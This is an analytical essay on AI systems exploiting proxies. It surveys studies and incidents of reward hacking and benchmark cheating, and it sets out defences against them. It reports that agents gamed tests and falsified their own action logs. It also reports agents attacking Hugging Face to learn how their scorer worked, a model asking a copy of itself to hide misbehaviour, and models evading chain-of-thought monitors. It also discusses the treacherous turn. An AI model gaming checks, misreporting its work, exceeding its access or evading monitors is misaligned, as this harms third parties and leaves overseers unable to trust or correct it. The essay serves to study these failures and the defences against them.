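A hijacked agent does harm for an outside attacker, but an agent can also exploit a proxy without one, when its developer trains it to score well and it finds an easier way to do so than the developer intended. The agent gets its skill at this from the developer, since training a model to find faults in programs also trains it to find faults in the program that grades it.

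An AI exploiter also gets far more practice. Suppose one attempt in 100,000 finds a loophole by chance. An outsider limited to 50 tries will almost certainly miss it. A model that makes ten million attempts in training will find it about 100 times, and each high score makes the behaviour slightly more likely. Models can also pick up loopholes after training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten consecutive games of the word puzzle Wordle, with memory that carried over between games and a hidden way to see the answer. They often needed several games to discover it, and a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. Part of that pattern may come from differences between runs. If half the runs cheated in every game and the rest never did, a run that cheated once would always cheat again, even if cheating had not made it more likely to do so.

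Agents that can run commands on a computer can act on the world as well as on the measurement. A job applicant can fake his own test score, but he can rarely alter the test or break into a firm that stores other people's results, both of which AI agents tried to do in 2026.

### The treacherous turn

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant's example of an AI exploiter is the treacherous turn. The goal G is that the AI does what people want forever. The proxy M is that it does what people want in training, while it is too weak to take over. Its own goal, $G_A$, is whatever it would do with the universe if it could.

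An AI with such a goal has a reason to score perfectly on M, since a low score would lead its developers to retrain it or switch it off. M and G therefore agree in every case the developers can check, and differ only once the AI is powerful enough to ignore its score.

Testing gives little protection against this. If failures happened at random, 10,000 test runs without a failure would put the failure rate below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. But a developer can learn nothing from the same clean record about an AI that is waiting for its chance. Damage would stay at zero as capability rose, then jump to a nearly total loss, and the AI's scores would probably improve until then.

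A treacherous turn requires an AI that has aims beyond its score, can tell a test from a real opportunity, and can hide what it wants. None of the cases below is a treacherous turn. The agents cheated to pass tests and left records that investigators could read.

### Larger agents in four simulators

The clearest early evidence on capability comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules during an epidemic, dosing insulin for a diabetes patient, and playing the video game Riverraid. For each faulty reward, they trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and measured how each network did on the true reward.

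| Task | Faulty rewards tried | True reward fell as networks grew | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Epidemic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Insulin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the abrupt cases, networks above a certain size switched to a different strategy. In one traffic task, cars joined a motorway from a side road. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let their car merge, which slowed the others a little. Larger networks stopped the car before it could join. With made-up numbers, if 20 cars all travel at 50 km/h after a merge, the average speed is 50. If one car stops and never arrives while the other 19 travel at 60, the average is 57.

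In the less dramatic insulin case, the proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the expected cost to a patient who could not easily pay. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit for low blood sugar at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units. Larger networks lowered the risk but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more overall. A patient with good insurance might still prefer that result.

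Pan and colleagues also tested measures of capability other than size. When they gave the traffic agent finer control of its car, its proxy score stayed about the same but the true reward fell. Longer training on Riverraid first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with reward models, but the size of the language model made little difference in their experiment. Size may have mattered more for Pan's networks because the larger ones could carry out strategies that the smaller ones could not.

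Capability did not always hurt. When a faulty reward told the Riverraid agent to survive while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points in the real game. (Some agents also found a bug that froze the plane at the start, where it could survive indefinitely without shooting.)

Checking whether the proxy correlated with the true reward would have missed much of the problem, because the two correlated positively in most cases, even while agents were exploiting the difference between them. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each of their three detection methods did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

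The networks were tiny by current standards, and the researchers chose rewards they knew to be wrong. But they measured the loss itself at several levels of capability, which later studies of language models rarely do.

### Cheating from one model generation to the next

Developers test language models on benchmarks, which are sets of automatically graded tasks. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 runs in which a model had passed a task, to see whether it had earned the pass. They counted a run as a violation only if the record showed the model deliberately using a concrete trick that was relevant to its grade. Language models judged the runs. Two of the researchers also checked 39 runs by hand. They agreed with each other on 31, and the language models' judgments matched theirs on all 31.

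The largest changes were on SWEBench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks from real software projects. A task counts as a violation in the table if any of the model's passing attempts on it was a violation.

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% |
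| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% |

The most common trick was to copy a reference solution that the test setup had left within reach. The later models in the rising part of the table cheated on many tasks where their predecessors did not, rather than just repeating the same tricks more reliably. Fable 5 cheated on 25 tasks where Opus 4.7 did not, and the reverse was true of one task. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 70 tasks where GPT-5.1 did not, and the reverse was again true of one.

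The falls in cheating are harder to interpret. A model that stops cheating on a task may fail it, and the task then drops out of the comparison. This explains only a little of the fall for Claude. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed, Fable 5 had cheated on 24, or 67%. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better behaviour, because they did not hold the test conditions constant, and a newer model may have had less access to the solutions. Zero violations in 96 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

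On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, the percentages were smaller but rose and fell similarly for OpenAI's models, from 1.3% for GPT-5.5 to 12.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and then 0% for Astra. Fable 5.1's figure instead rose from Fable 5's 1.5% to 3.0%, which is probably a difference of one task.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found no trend at all. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an automated monitor looked for attempts to cheat in tests of hacking skill, whether or not the attempts succeeded. Every model tried at least some of the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model:

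| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The differences among the three OpenAI models are small enough to be due to chance. The monitor probably missed some attempts, so AISI treats all the rates as minimums.

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore tried to cheat about equally often in AISI's tests, but Sol's share of confirmed violations on Terminal-Bench was ten times GPT-5.5's. Sol, the newer model, may have been better at cheating successfully. But the two tests also offered different loopholes, and that alone can greatly change the rate of cheating. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures the capabilities of AI models, found OpenAI's o3 cheating in 30.4% of runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another. Luo and colleagues cite METR's suggestion that o3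 could see the scoring program in the tasks where it cheated most. For reasons like these, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) declines to infer any general effect of scale from reward-hacking rates across models.

### A capability score that depends on cheating

Cheating also interferes with measuring capability. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. The resulting time horizon depended on how METR scored the cheating.

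| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

Estimates of how much work the model can do range from a day and a half to nearly seven weeks, a factor of about 24. Leaving out the runs in which the model cheated doesn't settle which estimate is right, because it removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. Counting those runs as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the tasks honestly.

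METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. A developer or regulator using the time horizon as a proxy for danger would have had no clear reading from the test.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, intending each agent to work alone. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents assigned them began looking for ways to cheat and found one another in the process.

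Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on its servers and spread further into its systems.

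Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents probably attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer, rather than to get the answers to their tasks. Within hours the agents had a way to produce answers that would pass as correct, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They hoped that records held by Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. The attack required no hostility towards the company, which bore part of the loss although it had neither chosen the proxy nor relied on it.

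The agents often knew that they were exceeding their task. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one that recognised the attack as out of scope and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack soon joined in.

At least 20% of the agents in the sample also showed interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and over 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. These were all small trials and easy to notice. In a separate summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people and were instead trying to deceive an automatic scorer. Wang and Huang had conjectured that a sufficiently capable agent would go from gaming an evaluation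 to degrading it, and the agents' efforts on ExploitGym look much like that.

The agents were more capable together than their model was alone. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. According to Wijk and colleagues, the group achieved results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even over a long run. A principal who tests one copy of a model may therefore underestimate what thousands of copies can do together.

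Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI model that the investigators call "highly persistent", and only about 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Persistence helps an agent finish a long job, but it also keeps the agent going when the job can't be done honestly. AISI saw something similar when a setup mistake made one of its tests unsolvable. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems. The attempt set off an alarm and did no damage.

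AISI had a more serious incident in another hacking test, which it ran 122 times with several models. It found that agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

The set-up was partly to blame. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. The writer and programmer Simon Willison wrote on his weblog that the outcome was "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions, and OpenAI added that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. In an October 2026 follow-up on why Mythos 5 had acted as it did, AISI still treated the case as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model's behaviour departed from what people intended.

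### Ability and tendency

An agent exploits a proxy only if it tries to and is good enough to succeed:

$$P(\text{exploit}) = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{succeeds} \mid \text{tries})$$

An AI's chance of gaming a proxy depends on its tendency to try and its ability to succeed. Its ability rises almost automatically as the model improves in general, but its tendency depends much more on training, which can strengthen or weaken it.

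*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) shows that a more capable model can be less likely to cheat. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 88.5% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 86.2%, and neither exploited a loophole. Weaker models, such as GPT-4o, solved fewer tasks and cheated in a little under 1% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate, 13.9%. Its developer made it from DeepSeek-V3 by further reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* compares the two models and reports that DeepSeek-V3 cheated in only 0.6% of cases. The further training may also have made the model more capable, because reinforcement learning improves problem-solving, but a 23-fold increase within one family suggests that rewarding results alone can teach a model to cheat.

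In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to cheat in training also cheated on two other sets of programming problems. They did so less often on the harder set, probably because cheating successfully was harder there too. But in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero were more likely to try to change the rules of a task when the task was hard.

GPT-6 Astra is the best example of a more capable model with a lower tendency to exploit, but its record also gives reason to doubt that pattern. It had no confirmed violations in the SWEBench Pro comparison, and OpenAI reports that it is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which monitors raised 34 serious flags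 for Astra, compared with 73 for Sol. However, they flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

AISI's September 2026 simulation points the other way. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. No real system was involved.

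A difference like this can come from a stronger tendency to attack or from a greater ability to succeed. Suppose an older and a newer model both try an attack in 30% of runs, but the older one succeeds in a fifth of its tries and the newer one in nearly all of them. The newer model then completes almost five times as many attacks, even though it tries no more often. But Astra might equally have tried more often.

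The two simulations need not contradict each other. Suppose one task in 1,000 offers the kind of opportunity that AISI created, and a model attacks in 30% of those. That would produce about 16 attacks in 54,218 tasks, and a model that behaved better elsewhere could still have a lower total. Training a model on situations the developer has thought of can lower the average attack rate without changing how it behaves in a situation the developer has not thought of.

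Similarly, the zero rates for Claude 4.5 on one benchmark were a poor guide to how later models would behave on others. Claude Opus 4.7, a later model in the same family, tried to cheat in 9.1% of AISI's runs and cheated on 24% of the SWEBench Pro tasks. Because the tests differ, these results don't prove that a tendency to cheat had disappeared and then returned.

### When fewer faults are visible

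A developer sees only the cheating that its monitors catch. Suppose a model cheats in 12% of runs and the monitors catch 90% of those cases, so the recorded rate is 10.8%. If the next model also cheats in 12% of runs but the monitors catch only 25% of the cases, the recorded rate falls to 3%, and the developer will probably conclude, wrongly, that the new model cheats less.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It had some evidence for this concern, as OpenAI had reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, and METR saw the model reasoning about being under evaluation.

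Developers rely heavily on a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working. According to OpenAI, models of Astra's class could evade monitors that read this reasoning. The finding comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitors. OpenAI saw no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and its researchers think the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

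AISI found that a model's chain of thought did not always reveal cheating, even when nobody had asked the model to hide anything. Models often cheated without reasoning about it, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. When asked afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

Models that are punished for cheating revealed in their chain of thought can learn to conceal their intentions, according to research Großmann cites. He also cites an experiment in which models fine-tuned on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. This suggests that a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. METR credits OpenAI for avoiding training against the chain of thought.

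### Evidence on damage

Most of this evidence is about how often models cheat, but the harm from each case can change while the frequency stays the same. AISI makes this argument about its flat rates. Suppose a weaker model cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs, always by searching for answers online, and each case takes an hour to check. A stronger model also cheats in 100 runs, but in one of them it breaks into another company's servers, which could easily be more damaging than losing 100 hours to checking.

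The direct evidence that damage grows with an AI exploiter's capability comes from Pan and colleagues, who studied small networks in simulators. Even there, the true reward fell in only five of nine cases.

The Hugging Face attack harmed a real company, but the investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the break-in. No weaker model was given the same impossible tasks under the same conditions, either. AISI's incident report counts the models' actions but not the resulting losses. Its 122 runs covered several models, so the 17 actions by Mythos 5 and two by Sol can't be compared as rates.

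Benchmarks come closest to measuring the loss, if the principal's goal is an accurate score. On SWEBench Pro, the share of unearned passes rose steeply with capability over several generations of models, then collapsed with the most capable ones. METR's results for Sol show how large the error in a score can become, but they cover only one model.

A direct test would give models of different capability the same tasks with the same loopholes and measure what the principal lost. No published study seems to have done this for language-model agents. Even that test would be little help in predicting the damage from more capable models if damage rises in jumps, as it did in four of the nine cases that Pan and colleagues built and as it would in a treacherous turn.

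## Does the damage still grow if the defender improves too?

Such a test would keep the loopholes fixed while the models improved. But real defenders improve too, because developers close loopholes and add checks, and can use better AI to do both. Whether damage keeps growing then depends on whether it follows the exploiter's absolute capability or only its lead over the defender.

Suppose the exploiter has capability A, the defender has capability D, and an attempt succeeds with probability

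$$s = \frac{A}{A + D}$$

If the attacker's capability A and the defender's capability D both double, the success rate s stays the same. The curve that Panfilov and colleagues fitted to jailbreaks also depends only on a capability gap between the two sides. But each success may do more harm as A grows, whatever the defender does. In the table, the harm per success equals A, so doubling both capabilities doubles the expected damage.

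| Exploiter's capability | Defender's capability | Success rate | Harm per success | Expected damage per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 91% | 100 | 91 |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 100 | 1,900 | 5% | 100 | 5 |

In the third row, the defender has improved as much as the exploiter, but the expected damage is still ten times its starting value. The defender would have to be 19 times as capable as the exploiter to bring it back to 5. When both sides improve equally, damage stays flat only if something else, such as a payment limit, stops the harm per success from rising.

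### Attack and defence with growing budgets

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, compared attacker and defender by how much computing power each uses. They worked mostly with classifiers, which sort a text into one of two categories, because a wrong label is an unambiguous success for the attacker. Their six classification tasks included spotting spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones and checking whether two passwords match. A seventh task tested whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests. They used models from the Pythia family (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and the Qwen2.5 family (0.5 billion to 14 billion).

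The attacks added a short string of tokens, usually nonsense, to the text. The strongest started with ten arbitrary tokens and repeatedly replaced one with a better one, using the model's internal calculations to choose each replacement.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack worked almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task that involved choosing the longer of two words, size made no difference.

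Howe and colleagues then defended the classifiers by adversarial training. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 of the attacked texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds than smaller ones to become equally robust, but they used more computing power.

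To compare the two sides, they asked how much computing power an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender spends more on adversarial training. If the relation is a straight line with slope k when both axes are logarithmic, then

$$\text{attack compute needed} \propto (\text{defence compute})^{k}$$

At a slope of 1, the attacker has to double his spending whenever the defender does. Howe and colleagues found a slope below 1 at every model size, though they give no exact values. At a slope of 0.5, for example, if the defender spends 1,024 times more, the attacker has to spend only 32 times more (the square root of 1,024) to keep his success rate at 2%. If both sides spend 1,024 times more, the attacker therefore spends 32 times what he needs to stay at 2%. Assuming his odds of success grow with the square root of his spending, his success rate rises to about 10%.

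The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, because larger models shifted the whole line towards higher attack compute. As a made-up example, suppose the defender uses 100 times as much compute, which at a slope of 0.5 means the attacker needs 10 times as much. If the defender also moves to a larger model on which the same training makes attacks take 20 times as much compute, the attacker needs 200 times as much and the defender comes out ahead. Howe and colleagues think defence could win in the long run if the trend continues. They also point out that larger models are more attractive targets, which is the problem of absolute capability again.

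The slope compares rates of growth, not the two sides' total spending. The attacker's figure covers an attack on a single text, while the defender's training protects every text the classifier processes. An attacker who has to optimise a new string for each of a million victims spends that amount a million times, so a 32-fold increase could make the attacks unprofitable even at a slope of 0.5.

These results have several limits. Adversarial training was the only defence tested, while companies combine it with others, such as separate models that screen inputs and outputs. The strongest attack needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for closed models. The defence also worked best against attacks like those in training. When the attacker moved the string from the end of the text to 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their protection and smaller ones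 kept less. When the string was at the beginning, no model reliably resisted. An attacker who invents a new method therefore gains more than these slopes indicate.

### Keeping the proxy hidden

A defender can also change the proxy. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant proposes keeping the proxy secret from ordinary adversaries, but doubts that this would work against superintelligent ones. *Building less-flawed metrics*, a guide to designing measures and incentives, explains why secrecy doesn't last even among people. Employees work out what their managers measure by seeing who gets rewarded, and managers may have their own reasons to help employees cheat. The guide recommends using a secret metric once and then changing it, as schools do with exam questions.

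How well replacing the metric works depends on speed. Suppose the exploiter needs six months to learn to game a new metric and the principal replaces it every twelve. Gaming then corrupts the metric half the time. If a more capable exploiter needs only one month, it corrupts the metric 92% of the time, and the principal has to replace it every two months to get back to half. In this example, the principal has to speed up by the same factor as the exploiter, because the share of time the metric is corrupted depends only on their relative speed.

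Software developers use hidden tests in a similar way. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data-format reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature and run them as often as they liked. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together. For a database, the visible tests checked grouping data and joining tables separately, and the hidden ones could combine both in one query. The specification already required everything the hidden tests checked.

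Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates was smaller for more capable models, but it never reached zero. Letting the agents search longer for a solution did not reliably eliminate the gap, and in some settings the worst gaps grew. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just memorised the test inputs.

Zhao and colleagues go too far in treating the whole gap as reward hacking. As *Countdown-Code* points out, passing visible tests and failing hidden ones does not by itself prove cheating, since an honest programmer can write buggy code. Weaker models may have larger gaps mainly because they are worse at making features work together. Hidden tests can also miss cheating. Three times in *EvilGenie* (2025), badly chosen test cases let a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4 pass both the visible and the hidden tests with a shortcut that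 did not solve the general problem.

The gap also grew with the size of the task. On tasks whose model solution had under 10,000 lines of code, the worst gap was 21 percentage points. On tasks with over 25,000 lines, it reached 100. Part of the reason may be that the number of visible tests barely changed. The short tasks averaged 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of code and the long ones 54 for 45,600 lines, so each test on the long tasks had to cover almost nine times as much code. If developers give more capable agents longer tasks without writing more tests, the agents will have more opportunities to cheat even if they are no more inclined to.

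A capable enough exploiter may also look for the hidden test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how their scorer worked.

### Random rules and simple ones

The principal can publish the rule but leave part of it to chance. Suppose a bonus depends on one of four measures, and faking a measure costs some share of the bonus. If everyone knows which measure counts, faking it pays whenever the cost is below 100% of the bonus. If the manager draws the measure at random after the work is done, each faked measure has a one in four chance of counting, so faking pays only when the cost is below 25%. Someone who can fake each measure for 20% of the bonus will fake all four, so the draw no longer protects the manager.

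Randomness therefore raises the capability an exploiter needs before gaming becomes worthwhile, much as raising a cutoff does. It has drawbacks even when it works. According to *Building less-flawed metrics*, people tend to see random rewards as unfair, and random weights match the goal less closely than carefully chosen ones.

Garrabrant's other suggestion is nearly the opposite. The principal chooses a very simple proxy and optimises it so hard that adversaries have almost no influence over the result. His example is a search for a plan to reach Mars. If the search is complicated, an adversary within it might offer a plan that builds a superintelligence, which gets people to Mars but also kills them. If the principal searches only for the fastest trip, a plan without a superintelligence wins, because building one probably takes extra time.

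Suppose the fastest clean plan takes 100 days and the adversary's plan, with its hidden extra, takes 130. The principal picks the clean plan and is safe. But if the adversary plans well enough to cut its version to 90 days, the principal picks that one. The method depends on the principal's search being at least as good as the adversary's, so it fails when the adversary gets far enough ahead. Hard optimisation also makes extremal failures worse. Garrabrant expects that the fastest plan would involve acceleration no human could survive. He stressed that his method was not a good one, just the only one he had.

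### Limits on optimisation and access

For extremal failures, Garrabrant recommends optimising less, which conflicts with his advice on adversaries. One way to optimise less is quantilization, in which the principal picks at random from the highest-scoring few per cent of options, and this can also help against an exploiter. If an exploiter plants one bad option at the top of a list of 10,000, a principal who takes the highest score always picks it, while one who picks at random from the top 100 does so 1% of the time. The exploiter would have to plant 50 bad options to have a 50% chance of one being picked. The protection therefore shrinks gradually as planting gets easier.

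A cap on the reward limits what the exploiter can gain. Suppose a salesman earns a commission on every sale, and each fake sale costs the company $50 to sort out. If he learns to fake 1,000 sales, the company loses $50,000. If he instead gets one fixed bonus for reaching 100 sales, he has no reason to fake more than 100, and the loss stops at $5,000 however skilled he becomes. *Building less-flawed metrics* warns that limits can turn into targets. When regulators capped the hours that flight crews could work, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible.

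A cap on the reward also doesn't limit the harm an exploiter does while pursuing the reward, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Limits on access do address this, since an agent that can't reach outside servers can't attack them. These limits work however strongly the agent pursues a high score, and Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks' Law likewise shows that some restraint is better than none. But an agent can try to get past a network block or a permission setting, and OpenAI had intended its agents to work alone. Restrictions on access protect a principal best while the exploiter can't yet break them.

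### Checks after the event

If the principal chooses the metric after everyone has acted, nobody can aim at it precisely, and the principal can ignore or punish obvious gaming. But people may suspect the principal of choosing the metric to favour someone. *Building less-flawed metrics* suggests setting the procedure in advance, for example by announcing which measures exist and letting a third party drop any that people have gamed.

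The deterrent depends on the chance of catching the exploiter. Suppose an exploiter gains 10 if undetected and loses 40 if caught. The exploit is worthwhile on average if the chance of being caught is below 20%. An exploiter who gets better at hiding and cuts that chance from 25% to 15% goes from losing 2.5 on average to gaining 2.5, so a small improvement can remove the deterrent. Later checks also can't undo an irreversible loss, so they wouldn't help against a treacherous turn.

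### Defenders who use AI

All these defences take work, and AI can do some of it. Anthropic asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) whether models could speed up alignment research as they already speed up the development of their successors. The most direct evidence so far is in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026.

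Chen and colleagues used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, reward hacking, flattering users by agreeing with them, and obeying instructions hidden in data. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and saw its score on three to five benchmarks, but never saw the test questions. The researchers rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's general ability, and they kept another benchmark secret.

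On all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic, the methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. When agents optimised against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to new tests, which supports using several imperfect proxies together.

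For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven. On deception, the automated method closed 85% of the distance on average across runs, while six researchers' methods averaged 20%. But Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

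The comparison favours the agents in two ways. The researchers could not test their ideas and improve them, while the agents tried about 150 methods per fault. The agents' figure is also the best of many noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods each had a random measurement error of 5 points, the best would appear about 13 points better than it was, an effect called regressional Goodhart. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and see the result as a reason to let agents produce candidates for people to refine, not as a direct contest. Cost is another reason, since an agent's model use cost about $4 an hour and a researcher cost $150.

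The check on general ability was also a rough proxy. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed because the check could not reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 corrected an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours it had closed 65% of the distance, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is encouraging for a defender who is behind, but it is weak evidence about a large gap, because the two models were only two points apart on a general capability index (156 and 158). No one tested whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning, the kind of training that seems to teach models to cheat.

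Chen and colleagues also expect alignment research to get slower relative to the rest of AI development. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. Some faults may show up only after an agent has worked for days, and there is no benchmark for a fault nobody has noticed.

A defender who relies on AI also depends on how that AI tends to behave. Suppose outside exploiters have a capability of 100, the defender's staff have 10, and the defender's AI adds another 100. By the formula at the start of this section, an attack succeeds 48% of the time. If the AI games the checks it was supposed to run, its 100 is added to the exploiters' capability instead, and the success rate rises to 95%. This increase is larger when the defender depends more on the AI.

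A monitor found that the automated researchers had cheated in 39 of 1,601 records (2.4%). In 26 of those, the agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents copied the format of the benchmarks into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the winning methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but they note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent more intent on a high score could tamper with the scoring.

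The monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the researchers it was checking, so it might have accepted shortcuts that they considered acceptable. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.
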